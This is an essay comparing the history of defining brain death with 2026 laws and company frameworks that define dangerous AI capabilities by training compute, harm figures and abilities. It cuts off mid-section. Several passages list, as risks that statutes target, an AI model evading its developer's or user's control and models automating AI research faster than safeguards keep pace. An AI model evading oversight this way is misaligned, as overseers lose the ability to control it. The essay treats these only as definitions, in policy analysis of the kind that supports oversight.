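# What the history of defining brain death suggests for legally defining dangerous AI capabilities

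## How death came to be defined by the brain, 1959 to 1981

Doctors declare brain death when a person's brain has permanently stopped working but a ventilator, a machine that pushes air into the lungs, keeps the heart and lungs going. Until the 1950s nobody needed the idea, because a person whose brain had failed stopped breathing and the heart stopped soon afterwards. Between 1959 and 1981, neurologists, surgeons, philosophers and legislators developed a set of tests for brain death and then a model statute, which most American states later adopted in some form. Disputes over the definition have continued since.

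People who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) now face a task that looks similar. They want a law or company policy to treat an AI model differently once it can do something dangerous, so they have to say what counts as dangerous and how to tell. Experts disagree about both, as doctors once did about death. Whether the history of defining death holds lessons for AI is open to argument, and much depends on how people arrived at the medical definition and where they had trouble with it.

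### What the ventilator changed

The brain has three main parts. The cerebrum, whose outer layer is the cortex, has most to do with thought, memory and feeling. The cerebellum sits below it at the back. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord, and its lowest section, the medulla, contains the centres that control breathing. Congress had told the President's Commission to study the legal and ethical side of defining death. According to the Commission's report, *Defining Death* (1981), consciousness probably depends on the cortex and the brainstem working together, and is not located in any one part of the cortex.

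The lungs fill only when nerve impulses from the medulla, part of the brain, make the diaphragm and the muscles between the ribs contract. The heart, by contrast, beats by itself as long as it gets oxygen, and the brain only adjusts its rate and force. Before ventilators, this difference hardly mattered. Destruction of the medulla stopped the breathing, and lack of oxygen then stopped the heart. If the heart failed first, the brain followed within minutes. A doctor who felt for a pulse and listened for breath was in effect checking the heart, lungs and brain at once.

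A ventilator breaks that chain. If a head injury or haemorrhage makes the brain swell until the pressure inside the skull exceeds the blood pressure, blood can no longer get in, and after ten to fifteen minutes the whole brain, including the brainstem, stops functioning. Dead neurons do not grow back. But while the ventilator runs, the chest still rises, the skin stays warm and the heart keeps beating. Some arm and leg reflexes may also persist, because they run through the spinal cord, which has its own blood supply. The President's Commission reported that in adults the heart usually stopped within two to ten days even with a ventilator.

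A less severe injury, such as four to six minutes without circulation, can ruin the cortex but spare the brainstem, which tolerates a lack of blood better. Doctors call the result a persistent vegetative state. The patient breathes unaided, yawns and opens the eyes but shows no awareness of anything, and can live like this for years. Karen Ann Quinlan, whose case was in American newspapers throughout the later 1970s, was in this state. She was never brain-dead, though the public often confused the two conditions.

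In 1959, the French neurologists Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described a condition they called *coma dépassé*, "beyond coma". Their patients lay on respirators in the deepest coma, without reflexes or detectable electrical activity in the brain. All of them died within days when their hearts stopped, and autopsies found extensive destruction of brain tissue. Even so, the two men hesitated to call the condition death. *History of brain death as death* (De Georgia, 2014) recounts that they doubted whether doctors had the right to end treatment based on criteria that purported to show where life stops. Wertheimer and Jouvet, also French, had fewer doubts and wrote in the same year of a "death of the nervous system".

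Robert Schwab, a neurologist in Boston, had already acted on that view. In 1954 he examined a patient with a massive brain haemorrhage who had no reflexes, no breathing and no activity on the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity taken from the scalp. Schwab and his colleagues considered the patient dead although the heart was still beating, and turned off the respirator. In 1963 he proposed those three findings as general criteria, and by 1968 he had reported on 90 patients who met them. None had survived, and every autopsy showed widespread death of brain tissue. Schwab and the French agreed about what would happen to such patients but disagreed about whether to call them dead already.

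### Organs and the question of homicide

Transplant surgery made it important what this condition was called. An organ deteriorates quickly once blood stops flowing through it, so for a surgeon the best donor is an otherwise healthy person with a fatal head injury whose circulation a machine still supports.

Guy Alexandre, a Belgian surgeon who had just returned from a fellowship at Harvard, took a kidney from such a patient in Louvain in June 1963, while the heart was still beating. *The first organ transplant from a brain-dead donor* (*Neurology*, 2005) reports that many of his colleagues thought this unethical. Alexandre told a symposium in London in 1966 that he required fully dilated pupils, no reflexes, no spontaneous breathing, a flat EEG, and a falling blood pressure that needed more and more medication to maintain. The last criterion reflects the order in which a dying brainstem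 fails. *Clinical observations in acute neurology* describes function disappearing from the top downwards, with the centres in the medulla that maintain breathing and blood pressure failing last.

Alexandre thought his critics' position was weaker than his own. They also removed organs from patients with destroyed brains, but they first switched off the ventilator and waited for the heart to stop. If they believed those patients were alive, he asked in an interview with Robby Berman of *The Times of Israel*, "Were they not murdering their patients?" He also told Berman that his own team did not ask the families for permission, a practice few would defend now. The surgeons took the organs at night and told the relatives in the morning that the patient had died.

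Christiaan Barnard's first human heart transplant, in Cape Town on 3 December 1967, brought the problem to wide public attention. *Christiaan Barnard* (Cooper, 2018) describes almost hourly coverage in the world's press of the recipient, Louis Washkansky, who lived for 18 days. Barnard did not rely on brain death. A car had struck the donor, a young woman, and a neurosurgeon had judged her injury beyond recovery, but neither South Africa nor any other country had a law on brain death. According to *Reperfusion Strategies in Donation After Circulatory Death Heart Transplantation*, a medical review, Barnard invited the state's forensic pathologist into the operating theatre. The team stopped the ventilator, and the woman's heart stopped. After five minutes without electrocardiogram activity, and with no breathing or reflexes, the pathologist pronounced her dead, and the surgeons then opened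 her chest.

These precautions served what ethicists now call the dead donor rule, which allows surgeons to take vital organs only from the dead and forbids them to cause death by taking the organs. Barnard satisfied the rule by letting the heart stop, at some risk to the organ. Alexandre satisfied it only if a patient with a beating heart and no working brain was already dead, which the law did not yet recognise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death*, a doctor who removed the ventilator or the heart from such a patient risked breaking homicide laws.

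### The Harvard report of 1968

Three months before Barnard's operation, Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Massachusetts General Hospital, wrote to the dean of Harvard's medical school about "hopelessly unconscious" patients. In January 1968 the dean set up a committee of thirteen, led by Beecher. Most members were doctors, including Schwab and the transplant surgeon Joseph Murray, who had taught Alexandre, but there was also a lawyer, a historian and a theologian. The committee's *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that August. Its stated purpose was "to define irreversible coma as a new criterion for death".

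The committee gave two reasons for wanting a new definition of death. First, better resuscitation had left hospitals with patients whose hearts beat but whose brains were irreversibly damaged, which was a great burden on the patients, their families, the hospitals and other people who needed the beds. Second, "obsolete criteria" could lead to controversy in obtaining organs for transplantation. Historians still argue about how influential the second reason was. The committee then listed four signs of a permanently nonfunctioning brain.

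1. Unreceptivity and unresponsivity. The patient shows no awareness of the outside world or of any inner need. Even intense pain brings no groan, no movement of a limb and no quickening of the breath.
2. No movements or breathing. Doctors watch for at least an hour. If the patient is on a respirator, they turn it off for three minutes and look for any effort to breathe.
3. No reflexes. The pupils are wide and do not react to bright light. The eyes do not move when a doctor turns the head or runs ice water into the ears. Blinking, swallowing and yawning are absent, and so, as a rule, are the tendon reflexes.
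4. A flat EEG.

The three minutes off the respirator test the brainstem. When a patient isn't breathing, carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, and the rising level normally makes the medulla trigger a breath. The committee therefore required a normal carbon dioxide level at the start, since a patient with too little might lie still only because the stimulus was missing. It also required that the patient had been on room air for the previous ten minutes. After room air, however, three minutes without breathing could further harm a brain that was still partly alive. By 1981 the medical advisers to the President's Commission recommended raising the patient's oxygen first and then letting the carbon dioxide rise.

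The first three signs could establish the diagnosis without the EEG, which was meant to confirm them where a hospital had the equipment. Yet the instructions for the EEG were the most detailed in the document. Technicians were to record for at least ten minutes and preferably twenty, with the amplification at double the usual setting. They were to use one channel to identify stray signals from the heart and a lead on the back of the hand to pick up interference from the room. The trace was not to change in response to a noise or a pinch.

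Doctors then had to repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later and find no change. They also had to rule out two reversible conditions that can mimic a dead brain: a body temperature below 32.2°C (90°F), and the presence of drugs that depress the nervous system, such as barbiturates. De Georgia reports that the National Institutes of Health later followed 187 patients with coma, no breathing and a flat EEG, and the heart stopped in 185 of them. The two survivors had drugs in their bodies, which shows why the drug exclusion mattered. Both also had pupils that still reacted to light, so they would not have met the third Harvard sign either.

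The signs worked very well for identifying brains that would not recover. Up to 1981, the President's Commission knew of no patient who had met them and regained any brain function. But it criticised the drafting. The word "coma" was odd in a definition of death, because it describes a condition of living people. The committee had not realised how commonly spinal reflexes persist or return. Nobody can test "unreceptivity" in a body that cannot respond, and the directions on breathing and on drugs were too loose. In some people with dead brains, circulation also fails before the second examination, which was required 24 hours after the first.

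Researchers had checked the signs by seeing whether the heart soon stopped and by looking for a destroyed brain at autopsy. A larger gap was that these methods can show that a brain is beyond recovery, but not that the person was dead on the day of the test. Mollaret and Goulon had hesitated on this point. The Harvard Medical School committee addressed it in one sentence, writing in effect that an organ that no longer functions and never can again is "for all practical purposes dead".

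### Why the doctors' agreement did not settle the law

The committee wrote that "no statutory change in the law should be necessary," because courts treated death as a question of fact for physicians to determine. It thought legislation would be needed only if the subject caused great controversy and doctors could not agree on the new criteria.

The court decisions that the Harvard Medical School committee cited a page earlier gave reason to doubt this. Judges used the definition of death in *Black's Law Dictionary*, a total stoppage of the circulation and of the functions that depend on it, such as breathing and pulse. In *Thomas v. Anderson* (1950), a California appeal court had to decide which of two men died first, and held that death does not occur "until the heart stops beating and respiration ends". *Smith v. Smith*, a 1958 Arkansas case, was closer still to the new problem. A car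 crash killed Hugh Smith on the spot and left his wife Lucy in a coma until she died 17 days later. The petitioner offered to prove, "as a matter of modern medical science", that the two had died at the same instant, since neither ever regained consciousness. The Arkansas Supreme Court would not hear the evidence. It took judicial notice that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead", treating the point as too well established to need proof.

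The committee was therefore only partly right about the courts. Whether and when a person had died was a question of fact, and judges listened to doctors about it. But the standard judges applied to that evidence was a rule of law, as the President's Commission later pointed out, and neurologists could not repeal it by changing their minds. The committee told doctors to declare death before turning off the respirator, because otherwise they would be turning it off on someone who was "still alive" under the strict law of the day. But this order would not protect a doctor if a court refused to accept the declaration.

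Some courts changed the rule themselves, but a judge has to wait for a suitable case and decides only that case. When murder defendants argued that doctors had killed the victim by disconnecting life support, courts generally accepted death by brain criteria. They often limited the ruling to criminal law, however, which left the definition of death unsettled for other disputes, such as those over an inheritance.

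In 1970, Kansas became the first state to define death by statute. Its supreme court had recently repeated the old standard, under which a person was alive until all vital functions ceased, "even if artificially maintained". A legislator who was also a physician proposed the bill, which passed without much debate. The statute gave two definitions. A person was dead when spontaneous breathing and heartbeat were absent and attempts at resuscitation were considered hopeless. A person was also dead when spontaneous brain function was absent and it appeared that further attempts at resuscitation or support would not succeed. Doctors had to pronounce death before they ended artificial support and before anyone removed an organ.

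The statute did not explain how its two paragraphs related to each other. With transplants so much in the news, it seemed to set one definition of death for ordinary people and another, easier to meet, for donors. The word "hopeless" added to the confusion because it belongs to decisions about whether to continue treating living patients. The President's Commission thought someone could misapply the first paragraph to a patient with some remaining brain function and repeated, apparently terminal, breathing failure.

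Maryland, New Mexico and Virginia closely followed the Kansas statute, and other states tried to improve on it. In 1972 Alexander Capron, a law professor, and Leon Kass, a physician, proposed a shorter text that allowed the brain standard only where artificial support made the old standard unusable. Seven states adopted versions of it. The American Bar Association's 1975 model mentioned only the brain, and five states adopted versions of that. A Uniform Brain Death Act followed in 1978 and a proposal from the American Medical Association in 1979. Several legislatures wrote their own texts. By the middle of 1981, 27 states had a statute, and in the rest a court might still apply the rule from *Smith v. Smith*.

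Most of these laws aimed at the same result, but their wording could matter a great deal. Connecticut had put its provision in its organ donation law. On 11 February 1981, doctors there found that Melanie Bacchiochi had irreversibly lost all brain function. The statute did not cover her because she was not a donor, and her physician would not disconnect the respirator. A Connecticut doctor observed at the time that she could have been pronounced dead that day if she had been a donor. In Maryland, a criminal jury could not reach a verdict because the statute was ambiguous.

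### The Uniform Determination of Death Act

In May 1980 Capron, by then executive director of the President's Commission, met representatives of the three organisations with rival models: the lawyers' association, the doctors' association, and the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model statutes for states to enact. They had no real disagreement about policy and needed only common wording. The result was the National Conference's *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (1980), or UDDA. The doctors' association approved it in October 1980 and the lawyers' association in February 1981, and the President's Commission recommended it to every state in July 1981. Colorado and Idaho were the first to enact it.

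The operative part of the Uniform Determination of Death Act is two sentences long. Under the first, a person "is dead" on either of two grounds. One is "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions", which restates the old common law and still covers the great majority of deaths. The other, which was new, is "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". The second sentence requires doctors to determine death "in accordance with accepted medical standards", which leaves the choice of tests to the medical profession.

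Nearly every word was a choice between earlier versions. The drafters wrote "is dead" because several of the models had said "shall be considered dead", which suggested a person whom the law calls dead and who perhaps is not. They wrote "entire brain" and then added the brainstem, knowing that this was redundant, to make it plain that a patient in a persistent vegetative state is alive. "Functions" lies between two alternatives. Scattered electrical or chemical activity in groups of cells does not count as a function, in the view of the President's Commission, because it does nothing for the organism as a whole. At the other extreme, some critics wanted doctors to wait until the brain was physically destroyed. The Commission's members compared that demand to an eighteenth-century one: in 1740, at the height of a public fear of premature burial, the anatomist Jacques-Bénigne Winslow had argued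 that only putrefaction proved death. (Whether the tests in use really detect the loss of "all functions" later became one of the most awkward questions about the Act.)

The drafters also deliberately left the UDDA without rules on the exact time of death, living wills or the withdrawal of treatment from the dying. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws advised legislatures not to attach it to their organ donation laws, the mistake Connecticut had made. A small survey of hospitals for the President's Commission supported that separation, since only six of the 36 patients whom doctors had declared dead by brain criteria became donors. At the four acute-care hospitals in the survey, about 8 per cent of all patients who died could have met the brain standard before their hearts stopped.

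### Concept, criterion and test

Much of the confusion between 1968 and 1981 arose because people used the word "definition" to mean different things. In 1981, the neurologist James Bernat, the psychiatrist Charles Culver and the philosopher Bernard Gert distinguished three levels. The concept states what death is, for instance the end of the organism as a whole. The criterion is the general condition that shows death has occurred, such as the loss of all brain functions. The tests are the procedures doctors use to show that the condition is met. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they considered the concept mainly a task for philosophers, the criterion a task for lawyers and doctors together, and the tests a task for doctors alone.

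Capron and Kass had counted four levels in 1972: a basic concept, general physiological standards, operational criteria, and specific tests and procedures. They thought a statute belonged at the second level. Their scheme mostly splits the lowest level of the three-level scheme in two. For example, "no reflexes" is an operational criterion, and putting ice water in the ear is one procedure for checking it. The word "criterion" can mislead because it means the general condition in the three-level scheme, so the "Harvard criteria" that doctors talked about count as tests there.

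| Three levels | Four levels | Harvard report, 1968 | UDDA, 1980–81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Basic concept | Barely stated: a brain that can never work again is dead "for all practical purposes" | Not in the statute |
| Criterion | General physiological standard | A permanently nonfunctioning brain, under the name "irreversible coma" | Irreversible loss of circulation and breathing, or of all functions of the entire brain |
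| Tests | Operational criteria | Unresponsiveness; no movement or breathing; no reflexes; a flat EEG as confirmation | Left to "accepted medical standards" |
| Tests | Specific tests and procedures | Three minutes off the respirator; ice water in the ears; EEG settings; a repeat after 24 hours | Left to "accepted medical standards" |

The Harvard text is almost entirely about tests, while the UDDA contains only a criterion. Neither sets out the concept of death behind them. The President's Commission did that in the long report it published with the Act, where it described life as the integrated working of the whole organism, with the heart, lungs and brain as the most closely connected parts. It argued that pulse and breath had only ever been signs of that integration, or "one window" on it. A ventilator can obscure those signs, but tests of the brain provide another way to detect the same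 event. The Commission admitted that giving the brain priority over, say, the liver or the skin was a choice, though one it had reasons for. It also decided that it did not need to settle every philosophical difference, because the leading concepts were all compatible with the statute.

Three criteria for brain death have competed since the 1970s, and they differ in how much of the brain must have stopped working. The UDDA contains the whole-brain criterion, under which a person is dead when all functions of the entire brain, including the brainstem, have irreversibly ceased. Its defenders usually argue that without a working brain, the body is no longer an integrated organism. Its practical attraction in 1981 was that it changed little, since anyone dead by the new standard would, without a ventilator, have been dead by the old one within minutes.

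Supporters of the higher-brain criterion hold that the irreversible loss of the capacity for consciousness is enough for a person to count as dead. They argue that what matters in a human life is being a person with a mental life, and that only a breathing body remains once that is permanently gone. Karen Ann Quinlan would have counted as dead under this criterion. By 1981 she had been breathing without a respirator for five years, and the President's Commission rejected any rule that would let doctors send such a patient for burial. It added that people disagree about what makes someone a person, and that medicine could not test for the permanent absence of consciousness with the certainty a statute would need.

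British doctors took a third course in 1976, when the Conference of Medical Royal Colleges, which speaks for the country's medical specialties, based the diagnosis on the brainstem. Under this criterion, death is marked by the lasting loss of the capacities for consciousness and breathing, both of which depend on the brainstem. The colleges still described the result as the end of all brain functions, so at that stage they disagreed with the Americans largely about what counted as proof. American doctors wanted an EEG or a blood flow study to support bedside tests of the brainstem. British doctors saw no need for either, provided they knew the cause was irreparable structural damage. As De Georgia notes, a patient whose cortex still produced some electrical activity could therefore be dead in the United Kingdom and alive in the United States.

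## What AI laws and company policies now count as dangerous

The same AI model can be over the line in Europe and under it in California, much as the same patient could be dead in the United Kingdom and alive in the United States. In December 2026, lawmakers and companies draw the line in three main ways. Some count the arithmetic that goes into training a model. Some describe a harm and attach a number of casualties or a sum of money to it. AI companies' own policies mostly describe abilities, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. (A few bills and contracts try to define artificial general intelligence or superintelligence instead.)

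### Counting operations

A compute threshold is a line set at a certain number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers train a large model by adjusting its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until its output improves. A compute threshold is attractive because the number of operations is a rough measure of the money and hardware that went into the model, and models trained with more operations have generally been more capable. Developers can also estimate the number before training begins, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested.

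The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. The Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. These companies must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, try to make the models misbehave in adversarial tests, report serious incidents and guard against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that the EU's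 AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026.

The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists more than one way for a model to enter this category. A model qualifies if "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks" show that it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model that it considers equivalent in capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

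"High impact" is a relative term. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the category covers the most advanced models at a given time, along with any others of equivalent impact, so the models in it may change. A model could be among the most advanced one year and ordinary two years later while remaining just as capable of harm. Whether a patient meets any criterion for death, by contrast, does not depend on the condition of other patients.

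A provider can try to rebut this presumption. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may send "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the category. The operation count therefore serves as evidence of danger, and the provider bears the burden of outweighing it with other evidence.

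For designation the Commission uses a list of criteria in Annex XIII to the Act. The original text at artificialintelligenceact.eu has seven:

- the number of parameters in the model, which is a measure of its size
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training, or a stand-in such as its cost, duration or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences
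- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

Only the item on benchmarks and evaluations directly concerns what a model can do. Most of the others concern its size, what went into training it, or how widely it is used, and the annex sets no pass marks or weights for combining them. Once the Commission has designated a model, its provider must wait at least six months to request a reassessment and must give new reasons.

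Even a simple numerical threshold is hard to enforce if only the company can count the operations. In November 2026 three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the groups want the EU to be able to verify compute use and evaluation results.

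California's threshold is ten times higher and serves a different purpose. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which train an existing model further. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer", and one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer".

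Training a model with more than 10^26 operations brings its developer under California's SB 53, but the Act does not presume that the model is dangerous. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework. SB 53 has no procedure for showing that a model above the threshold is harmless, or for adding a dangerous model that falls below it. The state's technology department reviews the definition every year, and the legislature told it to aim for thresholds that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A count of operations meets the first two aims better than any test of abilities could.

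### Describing the harm

SB 53 says what it is meant to prevent in its definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

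- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that is already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than this kind of AI model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

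The definition is less exact than its figures suggest. A court could count 50 casualties, but the definition concerns the *risk* of casualties, and its only guide to how likely they must be is the phrase "foreseeable and material". Two experts could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it poses a catastrophic risk. The words "single incident" are also open to interpretation. If a model without human oversight committed a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no one fraud would come near the threshold, and a prosecutor would have to argue that the whole series was one incident.

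SB 53 also defines "catastrophic risk" as something only a frontier model can pose, and it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model below that threshold falls outside the harm definition however dangerous it is. Connecticut's old brain death provision had a similar gap because it covered only organ donors. The California legislature recognized the gap in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed.

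SB 53 leaves it to large developers to define dangerous capabilities. Each must publish a framework describing how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer must then comply with that framework, which gives the thresholds it wrote for itself some legal force.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines catastrophic risk almost word for word as California does, with the same figures and the same 10^26 line. New York adds that a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage to property. Without this exclusion, stock market losses after an incident could easily exceed $1 billion. New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" its thresholds, while California requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" them.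 The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) records that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone.

### The federal bills of 2026

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced a bill that would replace much of the state legislation. It would bar states from placing new duties on developers over transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Obernolte said in his office's statement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, that the bill concentrates oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

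The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the thresholds of 10^26 operations, 50 people and $1 billion but changes the wording on weapons. California's definition covers "expert-level assistance", while the bill covers any assistance "that is not publicly available" and adds cyber weapons. Modest help with a secret step in making a pathogen could therefore count under the federal bill but not under California's definition.

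The bill also attaches heavier consequences to the definition. According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders suspending the development or use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent" catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as one that is present or impending. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding.

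The bill has a second standard, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", for the everyday supervision of the biggest companies. A model meets it if safeguards ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Under this standard, the same dangerous ability could be acceptable in a very useful model and unacceptable in a less useful one, whereas a fixed limit on ability would treat both models the same way. Applying the standard also requires someone to weigh benefits such as a cure for a disease against the chance of a massacre.

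Under the FRONTIER Act, independent verification organisations would do the weighing. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. To get a licence, a verifier would submit its own "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" to an Under Secretary of Commerce for approval. The Uniform Determination of Death Act similarly left tests to "accepted medical standards", but doctors already had a body of tests in 1980. Two AI verifiers could win approval for quite different tests.

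Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, circulated its own federal bill in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's description of the leaked text, in which the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. That description omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which California's definition includes. Independent evaluators would look for these risks, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

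SB 53 uses the familiar figures to describe a risk for which a company has to prepare, so lower figures would mean more duties for companies. Anthropic's draft instead uses them to limit when the government can step in, and a risk of 40 deaths would not be enough. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this would make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Within days of the leak, the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

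### Describing the ability

The statutes leave capability thresholds to the developers, so it is the companies' safety frameworks that describe dangerous abilities. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. The companies revise these documents often. The thresholds below are from editions in force during 2025, and some have since changed.

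OpenAI's framework of April 2025 had two levels, High and Critical. A model reached High in biology and chemistry if it gave novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defined novices as people with a basic technical background in the subject, and it measured the help against what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The baseline matters because an ordinary search engine also helps a novice a little, and the threshold counts only the extra help from the model.

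Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, a model reached a cyber threshold if it could significantly assist high-impact cyberattacks and so cut the money or other resources they required by a factor of ten or more. This reduction is hard to measure because nobody has a list of what major cyberattacks cost, and evaluators have to infer it from how a model performs on exercises.

Anthropic's 2025 policy set its threshold for AI research at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. The threshold does not mention any harm, but the worry is that such a model could speed up the development of even stronger ones until safeguards no longer keep pace. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act have no equivalent threshold, because their definitions of catastrophic risk do not include automating research.

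Companies and legislators also sometimes differ on how much harm counts as a disaster. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's figures are 50 people and $1 billion. A capability threshold based on OpenAI's definition could therefore miss a capability that matters under California's.

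### What each rule leaves blank

The debate about death distinguishes three levels (concept, criterion and test) that also make these texts easier to compare. Here, the concept is the kind of danger a rule is meant to prevent. The criterion is the general condition that marks a model as dangerous in that way, and the tests are the procedures that show whether a model meets that condition. None of the texts uses these terms, so the classification below is an interpretation.

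| Rule | Concept | Criterion | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk: large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | "High impact capabilities", judged against the most advanced models | More than 10^25 operations, as rebuttable evidence; otherwise benchmarks and tools that the Act does not name |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Blank: each large developer sets its own capability thresholds | Blank: each large developer chooses |
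| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Much the same, with wider wording on weapons | Capability thresholds left to developers; for the largest, benefits must outweigh the remaining risk | Each verifier proposes its own and an official approves them |
| Company frameworks, 2025 | Severe harm, for which OpenAI gave figures | Capability thresholds in words | The company's own evaluations |

The table omits the American 10^26 threshold because it fits none of the three levels. The threshold determines who has duties, much as a rule might specify which hospitals must have a procedure for declaring death, but it doesn't define which models are dangerous.

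California's SB 53 is nearly the reverse of the 1981 Uniform Determination of Death Act, which contains only a criterion, namely which functions a patient must have lost. SB 53 defines the concept, with figures, and leaves both the criterion and the tests to the companies. It specifies how many people must be at risk, but not which abilities in a model would put them at risk.

### One model under four rules

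AI laws and company policies define dangerous AI very differently. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and the model does very well on tests of breaking into computer networks.

The total is six times the EU's threshold, so the law presumes that the model has high impact capabilities. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks, a period that may start before training ends, because the company can work out in advance that it will pass 10^25. It could argue that the model is an exception to the presumption, but the cyber results would make that hard. The company would then have to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

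The model's training compute is 60 per cent of California's threshold, so it is not a frontier model and cannot pose a "catastrophic risk" under SB 53, regardless of its cyber results. The same would be true under the RAISE Act from January 2027, and under the FRONTIER Act if Congress passed it. But further training counts towards the total. If the company later used another 5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and SB 53 would cover the model, even if its cyber scores had not changed.

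If a more efficient company got the same cyber scores from 8 × 10^24 operations, the European presumption would no longer apply. The Commission could still bring the model under the rules by evaluating its capabilities or designating it under Annex XIII, though someone would first have to notice it. California's law has no similar procedure.

The operation count does not affect how a company framework classes either model. Under a threshold like Google DeepMind's in 2025, staff would have to judge from the test results whether an attacker could do the same damage for a tenth of the cost. If they decided an attacker could, the framework would require stronger safeguards. But SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework only for frontier models, so Californian law would not require the company to apply its own cyber threshold to a model of 6 × 10^25 operations.

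## The case for putting the criterion in law and leaving the tests to experts

None of the AI laws in force settles every question itself, and the lawyers who reformed the definition of death did not think a statute should. In *A Statutory Definition of the Standards for Determining Human Death*, Capron and Kass (1972) argued that a legislature should define the general bodily condition that counts as death, but leave out the philosophy behind that condition and the tests for it. The Uniform Determination of Death Act (UDDA) follows this advice, and some people now propose the same approach for AI.

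### Why a legislature should act at all

Capron explained the case for legislation to the Senate Special Committee on Aging in August 1972, shortly before the article appeared. He had drafted the article for a task force at what is now the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. Henry Beecher, who had led the Harvard committee and also sat on the task force, disagreed because he thought the public could rely on doctors to adopt the Harvard criteria in their own practice.

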